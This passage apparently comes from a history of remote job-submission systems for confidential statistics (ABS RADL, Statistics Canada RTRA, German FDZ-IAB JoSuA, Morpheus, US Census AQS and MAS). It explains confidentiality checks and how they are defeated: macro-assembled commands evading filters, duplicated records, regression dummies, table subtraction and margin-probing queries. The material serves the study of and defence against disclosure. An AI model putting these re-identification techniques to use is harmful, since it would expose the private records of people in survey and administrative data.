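Neither Rowland nor Weinberg and colleagues list RADL's forbidden commands or any limit on the number of jobs. ABS had no usage to report in 2003 because the system was new, and in 2007 Weinberg and colleagues still had no figures for its users, turnaround time or fees. RADL shows that an office can combine job submission with altered files, but these sources don't show how well its command limits worked.

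In 2009 the ABS began developing a tool for building survey tables, with a new analysis service to follow. DataLab, a remote desktop, eventually replaced RADL.

### RTRA, a short list of permitted procedures

Statistics Canada ran remote jobs by hand before it automated the work. Researchers emailed programs in SAS, SPSS or Stata, depending on the survey, and staff ran them without a command filter and read the output. Results took one or two working days, and users paid a fee.

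The service was small. Its busiest survey, on population health, received an average of 99 programs a month in 2001 and 40 in 2002, according to Rowland. At such volumes an office can read every program, so it has little need to restrict the commands users can submit. The National Research Council reported in 2000 that some Canadian users found remote access cumbersome and not interactive enough.

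Simard's *Real Time Remote Access at Statistics Canada* (2011) describes RTRA, the automatic system that followed. A working group first studied the systems of the Netherlands, Australia, the United Kingdom and Quebec. The pilot was running by spring 2010 and covered seven social surveys. Only employees of two federal departments could use it, and they paid no fee because their departments were helping finance the project. To save money, the team reused existing systems wherever it could.

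Users wrote SAS programs, but RTRA accepted very little of the language. The only statistical procedure it allowed was a modified version of PROC FREQ, which counts how many cases fall into each category. Users could also sort the data and use parts of the DATA step, the section of a SAS program that selects records and creates variables. Each user could submit 10 requests in 24 hours, with up to 10 tables in each.

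This quota would have been ample for the average LISSY user over a year, but it could have run out on a busy afternoon. Statistics Canada now counts only successful programs towards the daily limit of 10, according to its *System limitations*.

RTRA gave only weighted counts, which estimate the number of people in the whole population, and did not show how many respondents were behind each count. If each respondent represents 400 Canadians, three respondents appear as about 1,200. RTRA also edited the log to hide sample counts. A table could have no more than five variables, each with at most 500 categories, and could not show any area smaller than a province.

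### How RTRA rounded its tables

RTRA rounded every count in a table instead of leaving gaps, as ANDRE did. Ordinary rounding would have produced tables that do not add up. For example, a row of 12, 13 and 14 with a total of 39, rounded to the nearest ten, becomes 10, 10 and 10 with a total of 40. RTRA used controlled rounding, which adjusts some of the rounded numbers until the sums are correct. It might change the last 10 to 20, which is further from 14 but makes the row add up to 40.

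Simard's team chose this rounding method partly because it protects against a user who compares several tables. If two tables differ by one respondent, rounding will often hide or exaggerate the difference.

The difficulty is that every cell belongs to several sums at once, so fixing one row may spoil a column. A table with three variables of three categories each has 48 sums to satisfy. Including the totals, each variable has four positions, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 lines of cells in each of three directions. In general, for variables with a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ categories, the number of sums is

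(a₁ + 1)(a₂ + 1)...(aₙ + 1) × [1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + ... + 1/(aₙ + 1)].

A table with five variables of 6, 8, 4, 2 and 3 categories already has 3,921.

The program looks for a solution by trying one adjustment after another. In some tests a million attempts took about three hours, and more attempts did not always give a better table. The team therefore allowed fewer attempts for tables with many sums, aiming to finish ten tables in about 90 minutes. Large tables could still have totals that did not quite add up. Users of the pilot waited 30 minutes on average, and the slowest requests took three hours plus processing time.

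Despite these precautions, Simard rated real-time remote access as riskier than Statistics Canada's research data centres, where users see the confidential records. In a data centre an employee checks the results. Remote access relies on automatic checks, which may miss something, and no employee is there to notice that a user's tables reveal more together than separately.

### The three systems side by side

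The ANDRE entries combine rules from 1998 to 2012. The RADL entries come from the 2003 and 2007 comparisons, and the RTRA entries describe the pilot.

| | ANDRE | RADL | RTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | April 1998 | April 2003 | Spring 2010 |
| Software | SAS, later also SUDAAN | SAS, SPSS | SAS |
| Commands | Blocklist of about 30 words and symbols | No list in the comparisons | Allowlist: modified PROC FREQ, sorting, parts of the DATA step |
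| Job limits | One at a time, one hour each | None given | 10 requests in 24 hours |
| Output limits | 1.5 MB, later about 5 MB | Up to 30 individual records | 10 tables per request, 5 variables per table |
| Changes to results | Hides counts under five and some others, cleans the log | Largely automatic checks | Rounds all counts, edits the log |
| Role of staff | Check the first week, then random and doubtful jobs | Inspect output | Approve and support users |
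| Turnaround time | A few hours | Not available | 30 minutes on average |
| Fees | $500 or $1,000 a month, plus setup | Not available | None for the financing departments |
| Users | 45 in five years | Not available | A limited number in two departments |

### One regression under two sets of rules

A researcher might want to know whether teenagers are less likely to become mothers if their schools teach about HIV. Schools that teach about HIV may also spend more per pupil and have pupils from richer families, so comparing their pupils directly with those at other schools would be misleading. Researchers usually deal with this by using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor affects the probability of an outcome while holding the others constant.

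ANDRE's blocklist does not prevent this. The researcher submits the regression, and the coefficients come back within hours. Gambhir and Harris print output from a job with very similar variables, including HIV education, spending per pupil and teenage motherhood.

The RTRA pilot had no regression procedure, so the same program would not run. The researcher could request a table of teenage motherhood by HIV education and three other factors, and then fit a regression to the counts at home. But spending per pupil would have to be grouped into a few broad categories, the table could not include a sixth variable, and the rounding would distort the smaller cells. The researcher also could not calculate reliable margins of error without knowing how many respondents each count was based on.

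RTRA permitted frequency tables but not linear regressions, which looks odd if the aim was to permit the safest analyses. Simard reproduces a classification from European guidelines on checking output, in which frequency tables are unsafe and linear regressions are safe. The US Census Bureau's data centres followed the same reasoning and generally let researchers take out models but not tables.

Software can make a table safe by rounding it. A regression rarely reveals anything about one person, but spotting the exceptions takes judgement. For example, if all the explanatory variables are categories, the coefficients can reproduce a table of means. A human checker can recognise such a case and approve other regressions. To automate this, Simard's team would have had to write a rule for each exception and a program to correct the result.

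### Files, macros and loops

All three systems accepted a language in which users can write their own programs as well as call ready-made procedures. This makes checking the input much harder, because a program's text may not show what it will do.

Macros are the clearest example of how a user could evade a command filter. A SAS macro variable stores text that SAS inserts into the program when it runs. A user could store "pri" in one variable and "nt" in another, then put the two together after the word "proc". SAS would run PROC PRINT, although "print" appeared nowhere in the submitted text. ANDRE's designers avoided the problem by banning & and %, the symbols that macros need. As a result, a researcher who wanted the same regression for twenty outcomes had to write it out twenty times. In 2004 NCHS made one exception, with special permission, for GLIMMIX, a macro for fitting a family of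 regression models.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, made macros compulsory. RTRA users must now produce their statistics by calling standard macros that Statistics Canada wrote so that it could automate the confidentiality checks. These macros can round the results before the user sees them, whereas a macro written by the user can hide a forbidden command from the filter.

If one job could save records and another could read them back, checking each program separately might miss what the two did together. ANDRE let users create temporary data sets, which disappeared at the end of the job, but aborted any attempt to write a permanent one. It also banned data set names with more than one part. In SAS, a two-part name normally specifies the library a data set belongs to, and a one-part name normally refers to temporary storage, so the ban largely kept users to temporary data sets. RTRA returned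 finished tables as SAS or HTML files. The comparisons do not describe ABS's rules on saved files or macros.

Loops are harder to ban because so much ordinary work needs them. ANDRE's list includes neither the SAS command for a loop nor the one that adds a record to a data set. With these, a user could select the household with seven persons from the six-household file, copy it ten times and ask for the mean income. The result, €52,000, would be based on ten records and so pass a minimum of five, though a careful reviewer might notice that the standard deviation was zero. To stop this, a filter would have to track which person each record came from, because checking words or counts alone is not enough.

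RTRA's pilot allowed parts of the DATA step, so some manipulation of this kind may have been possible there too. But users could get results only through one procedure, which rounded everything. Statistics Canada therefore had to control the output of only that procedure, whereas NCHS had to anticipate the output of nearly every procedure in SAS.

The drawback is that each new statistic needs its own protection. Simard foresaw separate methods for cases such as medians in SAS, proportions in SPSS, and graphs, and called this burdensome but less risky. The alternative, closer to the Australian approach, was to alter the files enough that users could run many kinds of analysis without further checks. In 2011 the plan was to offer modelling within three to five years. Price's *Real Time Remote Access* (2014) still recommended RTRA for projects that do not need complex models. Statistics Canada's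 *Real Time Remote Access* now lists frequencies, means, percentiles, percent distributions, proportions, ratios and shares, but no regressions.

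## German research data centres check jobs by hand, 2000s to 2017

German research data centres mostly let researchers use any commands and had employees read the results, as Statistics Canada did before it automated the work. The research data centre of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) continued this until it was receiving about 1,800 jobs a year, then stopped checking drafts by hand.

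### Why Germany relied on job submission

German law distinguishes between two kinds of anonymous record. Formally anonymous records omit only names, addresses and other direct identifiers. De facto anonymous records omit enough detail that identifying someone would take unreasonable time, money and labour. Parliament introduced the de facto category in 1987. An earlier law had required complete anonymity, which offices could achieve only in exceptional cases, according to Zühlke, Zwick and colleagues (2005) in *The research data centres of the Federal Statistical Office*.

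Statistical offices may send researchers only de facto anonymous records. According to *Ein Remote-Desktop-Zugang zu amtlichen Mikrodaten in Deutschland* (vom Berge, Brenzel and colleagues, 2026), the prevailing legal view is that showing a record on a researcher's screen counts as sending it. This ruled out remote desktop access to the detailed files, so researchers who needed them had to visit a guarded room or submit jobs.

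The Federal Statistical Office opened its research data centre in 2001, and the statistical offices of the 16 federal states opened a joint one in 2002. IAB, the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, followed in 2004 with FDZ-IAB (FDZ is the German abbreviation for "research data centre"). Its main files record people's jobs and spells of unemployment day by day, in western Germany since 1975, as Antoni and Schmucker (2019) describe in *The Research Data Centre of the German Federal Employment Agency*. A former colleague could probably recognise someone's record from a few dates.

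Researchers write a program using a test file, and staff at the statistical offices run it on the original records and read the output. In 2011 researchers usually waited several days for results, according to Höninger's *Morpheus* (2011).

sdcTools concedes that manual checking is inefficient and prone to mistakes. Its advantage is that employees can decide case by case, whereas an automatic system blocks a procedure for everybody. ANDRE rejected every program that contained "first.", for example, but a German checker could accept the command if the resulting table was harmless.

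To speed up checking, the offices require researchers to comment every step of their programs, keep the log running throughout, and mark which output they want released and which is only for the checker. If the three South households in the six-household example were firms and their incomes were turnover, a researcher who wanted the total, €121,000, would also have to print the number of firms and the two largest values, €52,000 and €40,000. The checker could then see immediately whether one firm dominated the total, and would release only the total.

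Under another rule, researchers may request each result only once, so checkers have fewer earlier results to compare with a new one.

### From email to JoSuA

IAB's research data centre originally took programs by email. Employees copied each one by hand onto an isolated network, ran it, fetched the output and checked it. *Two issues on remote data access* (Jacobebbinghaus, 2007) reports that they were already automating parts of the review by 2007. But the number of jobs kept growing, reaching about 1,800 in 2014.

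In April 2015 the centre switched to JoSuA, a web application developed by the Institute for the Study of Labor in Bonn. Eberle, Müller and Heining (2016), in *A Modern Job Submission Application to Access IAB's Confidential Administrative and Survey Research Data*, describe the design, and FDZ-IAB's *JoSuA manual* gives the current details. A typical analysis goes through these steps:

1. After debugging the program on a test file, the researcher uploads up to 20 script files. One of them, master.do, starts the others.
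2. The researcher chooses "Internal Use" mode for a preview. JoSuA passes the scripts to a server on the isolated network, which runs them in Stata on the confidential data.
3. Software searches the output for forbidden patterns of text and deletes what it finds. It then converts the output into images with a watermark that reminds the researcher not to photograph them.
4. The researcher revises the program, previews it again, and repeats this until the analysis is finished.
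5. The researcher cuts the program down to the results needed for a paper or talk and submits it in "Presentation / Publication" mode.
6. JoSuA runs the program again, and a member of the research staff checks the output.

Staff also review any Stata add-ons that users upload themselves, and any scripts that users want to take to or from a guarded room.

| | Preview | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the output | Software | Research staff |
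| What the researcher gets | Images on a web page | Text files and graphs to download |
| Waiting time | Usually minutes, sometimes hours | Depends on the run and the review |
| Current limit per project | 9 jobs a day | 8 jobs a month, one at a time |
| Share of jobs in 2016 | 85% | 15% |

FDZ-IAB's *How to use JoSuA* gives the limits. The shares hardly changed in the following years, and Dummert (2022) again reported about 85% and 15%.

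If a publication job produces a problematic result, staff normally withhold the whole log file, or even the whole job, and the researcher has to correct the program and resubmit it, according to FDZ-IAB's *Data use in the FDZ infrastructure*. This saves staff from blacking out individual numbers and gives researchers a strong reason to check group sizes during the preview.

The preview filter is much weaker than the manual check. If it censors only the "list" command, a query for the mean income of seven-person households might well display €52,000. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that no filter catches everything and that the contract has to cover the remaining risk. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose access for up to two years, and in severe cases the whole university can lose it too. FDZ-IAB also informs other research data centres of the violation.

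A publication job can open data sets that the same project saved during previews, so researchers do not have to repeat hours of data preparation. This also makes the manual check harder. A user could copy one household ten times in a preview job, as in the ANDRE example, and request only the mean in the publication job. A checker who read only the second program would not see the copying.

### How many hours the checks took

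Eberle and colleagues report 1,800 jobs in 2014, before the change, or an average of 150 a month. By May 2016, after the change, there were about 700 a month from about 200 projects, and 15% of those jobs would be about 105.

| | Before JoSuA | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs a month | 150 | 700 |
| Jobs a month that staff checked | 150 | 105 |
| Hours of checking in the first quarter | 120 (in 2015) | 90 |
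| Minutes per checked job | 16 | 17 |

The 16-minute figure is the reported average for 2015, when individual jobs took from one minute to three hours. It is consistent with the other figures, since 450 jobs in a quarter at 16 minutes each take exactly 120 hours. The 17-minute figure is 90 hours divided by 315 jobs, assuming that the monthly rate of May 2016 also applied to the first quarter.

If staff had checked all 2,100 jobs in that quarter at 16 minutes each, they would have needed 560 hours, or about 2,240 hours a year. That is well over one full-time post, and the checkers are researchers with their own projects. Under the new system, they needed about 360 hours a year.

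This comparison probably overstates the saving, because researchers would have submitted fewer jobs under the old system. When each reply took a long time, they had good reason to put ten versions of a regression into one job. Now that previews arrive in minutes, they can submit the versions one by one. The same analysis also now counts as at least two jobs, one for the preview and one for publication. The measured saving is 30 hours a quarter, or 25%, while the centre was handling over four times as many jobs.

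Most of the earlier checking had gone into results that nobody meant to publish. If 15% of jobs were also for publication before 2015, about 102 of the 120 hours were spent on the rest. Researchers produce a lot of output just to see whether they have merged two files correctly, how many people have missing wages, or whether adding a variable changes the result. They look at it once and write the next version. In 2016 there were between five and six previews for every publication job.

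Researchers on an average project submitted 3.5 jobs a month. Three of these were previews, so they requested a manual check about once every two months. Staff spent an average of 27 minutes a quarter on checks for each project.

Heavier use could quickly increase the checking workload. At 16 minutes a job, a project that used its full current allowance of eight publication jobs a month would take about two hours of staff time. If all 200 projects had done that, they would have submitted 1,600 jobs a month instead of 105, and checking them would have taken 427 hours.

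The checkers' workload also depends on the size of each job. JoSuA accepts up to 20 result files per job, totalling up to 8 megabytes, which would fill over 2,000 pages if it were all text. A checker who spent the average 16 minutes on a job with 20 files would have 48 seconds for each file. FDZ-IAB therefore tells researchers to switch off every command whose results they do not need for the publication.

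In a 2017 survey, researchers called the new JoSuA system an improvement but wanted it to be easier to use. Antoni and Schmucker promised money for further development. The research data centre of IQB, a German education institute, also offers access through JoSuA, according to IQB's *Data access*.

### Morpheus, which allowed every command

Four years before JoSuA, Julia Höninger of the State Statistical Institute Berlin-Brandenburg had proposed Morpheus, another way to spare staff from checking drafts. Researchers would work on a copy of the data that the office had altered by swapping values between records, adding random errors or replacing some values with estimates. They could browse the records and use any command, including "list". The system would run each program on the original data at the same time, but keep those results hidden. Researchers would see the result from the altered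 data and a measure of how far it might be from the original result.

For example, a researcher might learn that incomes rose by 10%, plus or minus 2 percentage points, and could safely conclude that they rose. If the margin were 20 points, the researcher would have to request a manually checked result from the original data. Staff would also check the final results for publication, as they later did in JoSuA.

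The margin must not give away the original result. If Morpheus reported the exact difference and its direction, anyone could add it to the altered result and get the original. Höninger therefore left out the direction and enlarged the difference by a random factor:

reported margin = |original result − altered result| × u, where u is between 1 and a secret upper limit.

An earlier version let u fall below 1 about as often as not, but this would have made the altered result look more accurate than it was. The factor also has to stay the same when somebody repeats an analysis, because otherwise a user could run the analysis many times and work out the range of u from the answers.

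Unlike a blocklist, this method doesn't require the office to anticipate how a program might print a record. A user who assembled the word "print" from two macros, or triggered an error message that displayed raw data, would see only altered records. Researchers can use the whole statistics package and look at an outlier to find out why a regression gives strange results.

But the margin is also calculated from the original data, so it can reveal information about them. Suppose the office has changed the income of household 5 from €52,000 to €49,000. If a user asks for the mean income of seven-person households and u is 1.4, Morpheus reports €49,000 with a margin of €4,200. The user can tell that the true income is between €44,800 and €53,200.

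A cleverer user could get the exact figure by asking yes-or-no questions. The user creates a variable that is 1 if income is above €50,000 and 0 otherwise, and asks for its mean among households with seven persons. The altered data give 0. If the margin is also 0, the original answer is 0, because multiplying a difference of zero by u gives zero. If the margin is not 0, the original answer must be 1. Each question can halve the range of possible incomes, so 17 questions would be enough to find any income up to €131,000 to the nearest euro. Höninger listed the treatment of zero differences as an open problem, which is serious when every command is allowed.

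### What Morpheus cost in accuracy

Höninger tested a prototype for Stata with data on German manufacturing firms. The average share of exports in 48,305 records was 14.71% in the altered data, with a margin of 0.06 points. A regression then estimated how a firm's productivity varied with exporting and with the number and skills of its workers.

The altered data gave an estimate for exporting that was off by only 0.3%, but the estimate for the number of workers was off by 41%. The estimate for the square of the number of workers passed a strict test of statistical significance in the altered data but only a weaker one in the original. Höninger considered the quality good throughout, which seems fair for a study of exports, but a researcher interested in the effect of firm size would have needed the original results much earlier.

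The office would also have to prepare an altered copy of every data set. The copy would need the same number of records and the same categories as the original, so the office couldn't merge detailed categories into broader ones. Höninger expected offices to reuse most of this work for each new wave of a survey.

Morpheus is not among the access modes that vom Berge and colleagues list for the statistical offices in 2026.

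### What IAB offers now

FDZ-IAB now serves well over 1,000 users, according to *Manuals for Remote Data Access and On-Site Use at the FDZ*. They can visit a guarded room or submit jobs through JoSuA. For four data products, they can also use a remote desktop from the offices of research institutions in Germany.

The remote desktop works a little like Morpheus. Researchers see altered data, and their final results come from a run on the original data, but the remote desktop alters only the most sensitive details. For example, it swaps people's districts of residence at random within the same federal state, which keeps tables by state correct but makes tables by district incorrect. It alters detailed occupations, industries and nationalities in a similar way. Researchers who don't need such details can use broader categories, which are unaltered.

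Unlike Morpheus, the remote desktop does not report a margin of error. To find out how far off a result is, researchers have to run the program in JoSuA's preview mode, which FDZ-IAB's *Remote data access via remote desktop* recommends doing regularly. These previews take up no staff time. Results for publication must also go through JoSuA, which prevents researchers from accidentally publishing numbers from the altered data. Because JoSuA runs only Stata, the remote desktop offers only Stata.

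The statistical offices started regular remote desktop access in January 2025, initially with hospital records and a large household survey. They removed enough detail from these files that researchers can publish results from them without rerunning the analysis on the originals, though staff still check the output by hand. Business statistics would lose too much detail this way to be useful for many research questions, so researchers who work with them still have to visit a guarded room or send in a program for staff to run.

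## Permitted queries that still revealed records, 2000 to 2016

A regression can reveal one household's exact income even if the program contains no forbidden command and the output listing contains no individual records. Statistical offices nevertheless generally treated regressions as safer than tables.

### How a regression reveals an income

In the six-household example, suppose a researcher creates a variable that is 1 for households with seven persons and 0 for all others. Statisticians call this a dummy variable. Regressing income on it gives

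income = €31,600 + €20,400 × dummy.

Regressing the incomes of six households on a dummy that is 1 only for household 5 gives an intercept and a coefficient. The intercept is the mean income of the other five households, and the coefficient is the difference between household 5's income and that mean. They add up to €52,000, household 5's income. The regression used all six households, so it would pass a minimum of five observations.

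More explanatory variables do not protect the household. If the researcher adds district, the result is

income = €29,667 + €4,833 × South + €17,500 × dummy.

Household 5 is in the South, so the three numbers again add up to €52,000. A dummy that is 1 for only one record makes the prediction for that record exact, however many other variables the regression contains. The user only needs to know the household's other characteristics to add up the right coefficients.

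*Data Dissemination and Disclosure Limitation in a World Without Microdata* (Gomatam, Karr and colleagues, 2004) describes this problem and suggests that a server should accept a dummy variable only if it is 1 for at least three records with differing outcomes. But a user can get almost the same effect without a dummy. In the example, the variable 1/(|persons − 7| + 0.001) is 1,000 for household 5 and between 0.17 and 0.33 for the others. Because household 5 is so far from the rest, the regression line passes almost exactly through its point, and its predicted income is within €2 of the true figure.

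Gomatam and colleagues therefore also wanted servers to refuse most transformations that subtract a number from a variable, but allow ordinary ones such as logarithms and square roots. They considered these attacks mostly hypothetical, because few regression servers existed and they knew of none that allowed transformations. LISSY and ANDRE users, however, wrote their own programs and could presumably have created such a variable in one line.

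### Rebuilding a regression that the server refused

An office may want to keep a whole relationship secret, for example if seemingly harmless car expenses turn out to predict medical expenses well. Refusing that one regression is not enough, because the coefficients of a linear regression depend only on the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. A user can find the covariance of two variables by regressing one on the other and multiplying the coefficient by the variance of the explanatory variable. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so 45 small regressions are enough to work out any large one.

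To prevent this, the server has to refuse every regression that contains both sensitive variables. Even then, other results limit what the withheld correlation can be. If two variables each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62.

Gomatam and colleagues looked for the best compromise between usefulness and risk by simulating 200 records with one sensitive variable and nine others. They compared 510 ways of choosing which of the nine could appear in a regression with the sensitive one. In one data set, three of the nine predicted the sensitive variable well. Every choice that allowed at least one of these three was both useful and risky, and the rest were neither. This makes it hard for any office to choose what to allow, because a relationship that interests researchers is often the one that helps an intruder.

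A server could also take its earlier answers into account when deciding whether to answer a new query. Gomatam and colleagues called this a dynamic server and pointed out that it would eventually be unable to answer anything new safely. Which queries it had answered by then would depend on who asked first, and one group of users could use up the answers that were safe to release. Gomatam and colleagues left open whether such a server was possible.

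### Why enthusiasm cooled in Germany

In 2010, Ronning, Bleninger and colleagues wrote that "the euphoria for this approach has cooled down a bit". They wrote *Remote Access – Eine Welt ohne Mikrodaten??* ("a world without microdata") for a German project on automatic checks for remote jobs with business data.

One concern was the saturated model, a regression with a separate coefficient for every combination of categories. Such a model reproduces a table of means, so an office that had hidden the table's small cells could still release their values as regression coefficients. Logistic regressions can reproduce tables of counts in the same way.

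Ronning and colleagues expected that offices would need considerable statistical expertise to catch queries that revealed records. They also expected offices to refuse results when a researcher used region or industry as an explanatory variable, or to allow only broad groups of regions and industries. Either restriction would remove much of the advantage of remote job submission, since anonymised files already offered broad groups.

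In *Remote data access and the risk of disclosure from linear regression*, Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011) tested simple linear regressions on the IAB Establishment Panel, a German survey of establishments, and found that an intruder with commonly available background information could use them to learn sensitive values. An office can easily stop these attacks once it knows about them, but they warned that there might be many others, some of them not obvious.

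One permitted query that could reveal records was factor analysis, which condenses many variables into a few underlying factors. Researchers mainly want the loadings, which show how closely each variable is related to each factor, but the output usually also includes a score for every record. In *Disclosure risk from factor scores* (2014), Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning used a German establishment survey to show that these scores can reveal sensitive information. They recommended monitoring all queries and always withholding results for individual records.

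A regression can also reveal a value by accident, for example when it includes an ordinary industry dummy and the sample contains only one firm in that industry. Vogel (2011), in *Enthüllungsrisiko beim Remote Access*, concludes that checkers cannot rely on the number of observations and have to examine every variable in the regression.

Ritchie disagrees that this makes regressions unsafe and argues that the coefficients of linear regressions pose no substantive risk in realistic environments. Ritchie thinks contrary findings arise partly because researchers confuse bad statistics with disclosure or fail to identify where the risk comes from. The six-household case supports this to some extent, because the leak comes from a dummy variable that singles out one household, and the user could have got the same figure by asking for a mean.

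The disagreement matters much more for an automatic server open to everybody than for a data centre with vetted researchers and human checkers. The checkers would probably question a request for a coefficient for one household, but nobody would notice it on the server.

### Rounding, noise and dropped records

Offices could also let a query run and then change the result slightly. Rounding is the simplest way, but it does not reliably hide a value. If a server rounded the two coefficients in the first regression to the nearest thousand, it would report €32,000 and €20,000, which still add up to €52,000.

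Random noise is harder to remove, provided it stays the same whenever a user repeats a query, as the random factor does in Höninger's Morpheus. If the server drew new noise each time, with a typical size of €5,000, a user could average 100 runs and be off by only about €500.

Privacy-Preserving Analytics, a 2008 Australian proposal by Sparks, O'Keefe and colleagues, added limits on the number of queries. Lucero, Freiman and colleagues (2011) report in *The Microdata Analysis System at the U.S. Census Bureau* that the system tracked each user's regressions, allowed a large but limited number for each outcome variable, and prevented users from making too many closely related requests. Sparks and colleagues also suggested regression methods that give less weight to unusual records, and box plots in place of scatterplots.

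These protections assume that the attacker knows little about the data, but Chipperfield (2014), in *Disclosure-Protected Inference with Linked Microdata Using a Remote Analysis Server*, considered one who knows a lot. Suppose a tax office and a health department each supply records about the same people, and a third organisation links them and lets analysts submit queries. The tax office still has its own records, so it knows the income of everybody in the linked file and can use query results to learn about their health. In a study limited to yes-or-no variables, Chipperfield found that dropping records, rounding coefficients and restricting the choice of models can all be ineffective here.

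The Australian Bureau of Statistics offered two services for custom tables, TableBuilder and DataAnalyser, that did not require approval of each user's project. In 2016 DataAnalyser was still a test version with limited use. *Evaluating a Remote Access System* (Freiman, Schar and colleagues, 2016) counts both among the table servers that often give results for larger areas than the US Census Bureau wanted to offer, and so need less protection. The Census Bureau wanted anyone on the internet to be able to query its confidential records, down to neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people.

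### The Advanced Query System

The Census Bureau's website offered billions of ready-made estimates in the 2010s, but users could not combine them freely. Someone studying a three-county area could add up the three counties' tables, but could not calculate an accurate margin of error for the total. A custom table from the American Community Survey, the bureau's largest household survey, cost at least $3,000 and took at least eight weeks.

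After the 2000 census, the bureau had offered an alternative called the Advanced Query System. Users chose an area, a group of people and some variables, and the system produced the table from the confidential census records. Users very much wanted its features, but its contract expired after a short time, according to Schar, Freiman and Lauger in *Developing and Testing the Microdata Analysis System at the U.S. Census Bureau*.

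The system did not alter the numbers in a table. It either released the whole table or refused it, according to three rules:

- The mean number of people per cell had to exceed a set minimum.
- The median number of people per cell had to exceed another minimum.
- Among the cells that were not empty, the share containing exactly one person could not exceed a set maximum.

The bureau keeps the three limits secret. An invented table from Freiman and colleagues helps to show what the rules can and cannot catch.

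| | Age 0–17 | Age 18–64 | Age 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 31 | 41 | 1 |
| Female | 59 | 26 | 53 |

The table shows that the area has only one man aged 65 or over. The mean is about 35 people per cell and the median is 36, so reasonable minimums for either would not stop the table. One cell in six contains a single person, so the third rule would stop it only if the maximum share of such cells were below 17%.

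The system also let users merge the bureau's age groups but not split them, and for a small area they might get seven age groups instead of 14. A table covering several areas had to pass the rules in each area separately. Otherwise, a user whose table for one neighbourhood had failed could have requested the same table for a large region with and without that neighbourhood, then subtracted one from the other to get the neighbourhood's figures.

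### The Microdata Analysis System

In 2005 the bureau hired a contractor to prototype a more ambitious successor, the Microdata Analysis System (MAS). The bureau had been testing whether outsiders could match its public files to other databases. *Recent Work on the Microdata Analysis System at the Census Bureau* (Lucero, Singh and Zayatz 2009) reports that the bureau had found and fixed a few small problems but expected more as more data appeared online. Users feared that the bureau would respond by removing detail from the public files. With MAS, they could instead query the detailed records without seeing them.

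MAS was meant for journalists, policy makers, teachers and students with fairly simple questions. They would pick variables from a list, drag them into an equation and choose from a few kinds of analysis. Because they would not write programs, MAS had no command filter for them to evade. The service would be free, and no staff would monitor it.

Users could restrict an analysis to a group of people, which the bureau called a universe. In the 2009 prototype, they could define it with up to four variables, and every separate part of it had to contain at least 75 people. For example, MAS would have rejected a universe of 99 women in one income range and 60 men in another because there were too few men, even though the total was 159. MAS also rejected a universe if the table used to define it had a total of one or two people in certain rows or columns. The bureau later replaced the published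 minimum of 75 with a secret number.

Users had to choose income ranges from a fixed set. Otherwise, someone could request one table for people earning at least $43,880 and another for those earning at least $43,881. Subtracting the second from the first would leave the people who earned exactly $43,880, perhaps only one person.

MAS limited regressions in response to the attacks that Gomatam and others had described. A regression could have up to 20 explanatory variables, and the only transformations allowed were the square, the square root and the natural logarithm. MAS left out dummies for very small categories and did not allow saturated models made up of dummies. It also withheld regressions that predicted the outcome almost perfectly.

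MAS never showed real residuals, since they reveal the actual values. But researchers use plots of residuals to check whether a straight line suits the data, so MAS drew plots of artificial ones. It generated artificial values of an explanatory variable and gave each an artificial residual with three parts:

artificial residual = average real residual near that value + deviation of a nearby real record from that average + random noise.

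The plot could then show a curve or a widening spread, as the real one would, without revealing any real residual exactly. MAS cut off values beyond four standard deviations in either direction to hide outliers.

### The Drop q Rule

None of these limits prevented a user from subtracting one table from another. Lucero and colleagues give the example of an area with one non-citizen. A user requests a table of sex by employment for all residents and another for citizens only. The tables differ by one person, so subtracting them reveals that person's sex and employment status.

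To prevent this, MAS removed a few people at random before every analysis. The bureau called this the Drop q Rule. MAS chose a number q between 2 and a maximum k, with equal probability, and removed q people from the universe. The two tables in the example would then differ by the non-citizen and also by the people removed from each. Subtracting one table from the other would usually produce a meaningless mixture of positive and negative numbers.

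MAS removed the same people from a universe no matter who chose it or how often, so nobody could average the results. It did this by deriving the random numbers from the list of people in the universe, so it did not have to store every selection.

The subtraction works only if MAS happens to remove the same number of people from both universes and these people fall into the same cells. The probability that both numbers are equal is 1/(k − 1), so

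probability of a correct disclosure ≤ 1/(k − 1).

With a maximum of seven, this is about 17%. The best case for the bureau is when people are spread evenly over the cells. For a table with four cells, the formula of Lucero and colleagues then gives about 0.8%. Their simulated attacks on 978 survey records generally agreed with the formula to two decimal places. The user would also sometimes get a convincing but wrong result.

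Earlier versions of MAS had a serious weakness because they removed a fixed number of people, one or two, from each universe. Suppose an area has 1,000 residents, including one Korean War veteran. A user defines one universe as everybody in the area plus everybody in another state, and a second as the same people without the veteran. The user then requests separate tables for the area and the state. If the state's file has a million people, MAS will almost certainly remove people only from the state, and the figures for the area will be exact.

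Increasing q, the number of people MAS removes from each universe, barely helps. If it removed seven from each, the chance that none of the 14 came from the area would still be about 99%. In 2011 the bureau was looking for further rules to stop this.

The bureau had also paid outside researchers to attack a prototype that lacked the Drop q Rule. They ran many queries, searched for universes that were almost the same, and succeeded in several cases. Lucero and colleagues suggested making users wait between queries, which would slow such a search but not a user who already knew which person to look for.

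### Testing the rules on the American Community Survey

By the mid-2010s the bureau planned MAS as part of a new platform for publishing its data, and first had to decide how to protect tables. It went back to the three rules of the Advanced Query System and tested them on American Community Survey data from 2009 to 2013, in which it had already swapped the locations of a small number of easily identified households. The smallest areas in the test were census tracts, which average 4,000 people.

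The attack used subtraction again. In the invented table above, the area has one man aged 65 or over. A user who wants to know whether that man is a veteran requests two more tables.

| | In the armed forces | Veteran | Not a veteran |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 6 | 9 | 58 |
| Men under 65 | 6 | 8 | 58 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The man is a veteran. The user can repeat this with other variables, such as race or employment, to put together part of the man's record. Freiman and colleagues warn that the user could then look for the same record in the bureau's public file, which might reveal who he is and much more about him.

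The bureau's staff made a table of sex by age for every tract in the country. In the tables that passed the rules, they found 12,420 people who were each the only person of their sex and age group in their tract's sample. They then tried to recover 21 other variables for each person, under a looser and a stricter version of the rules.

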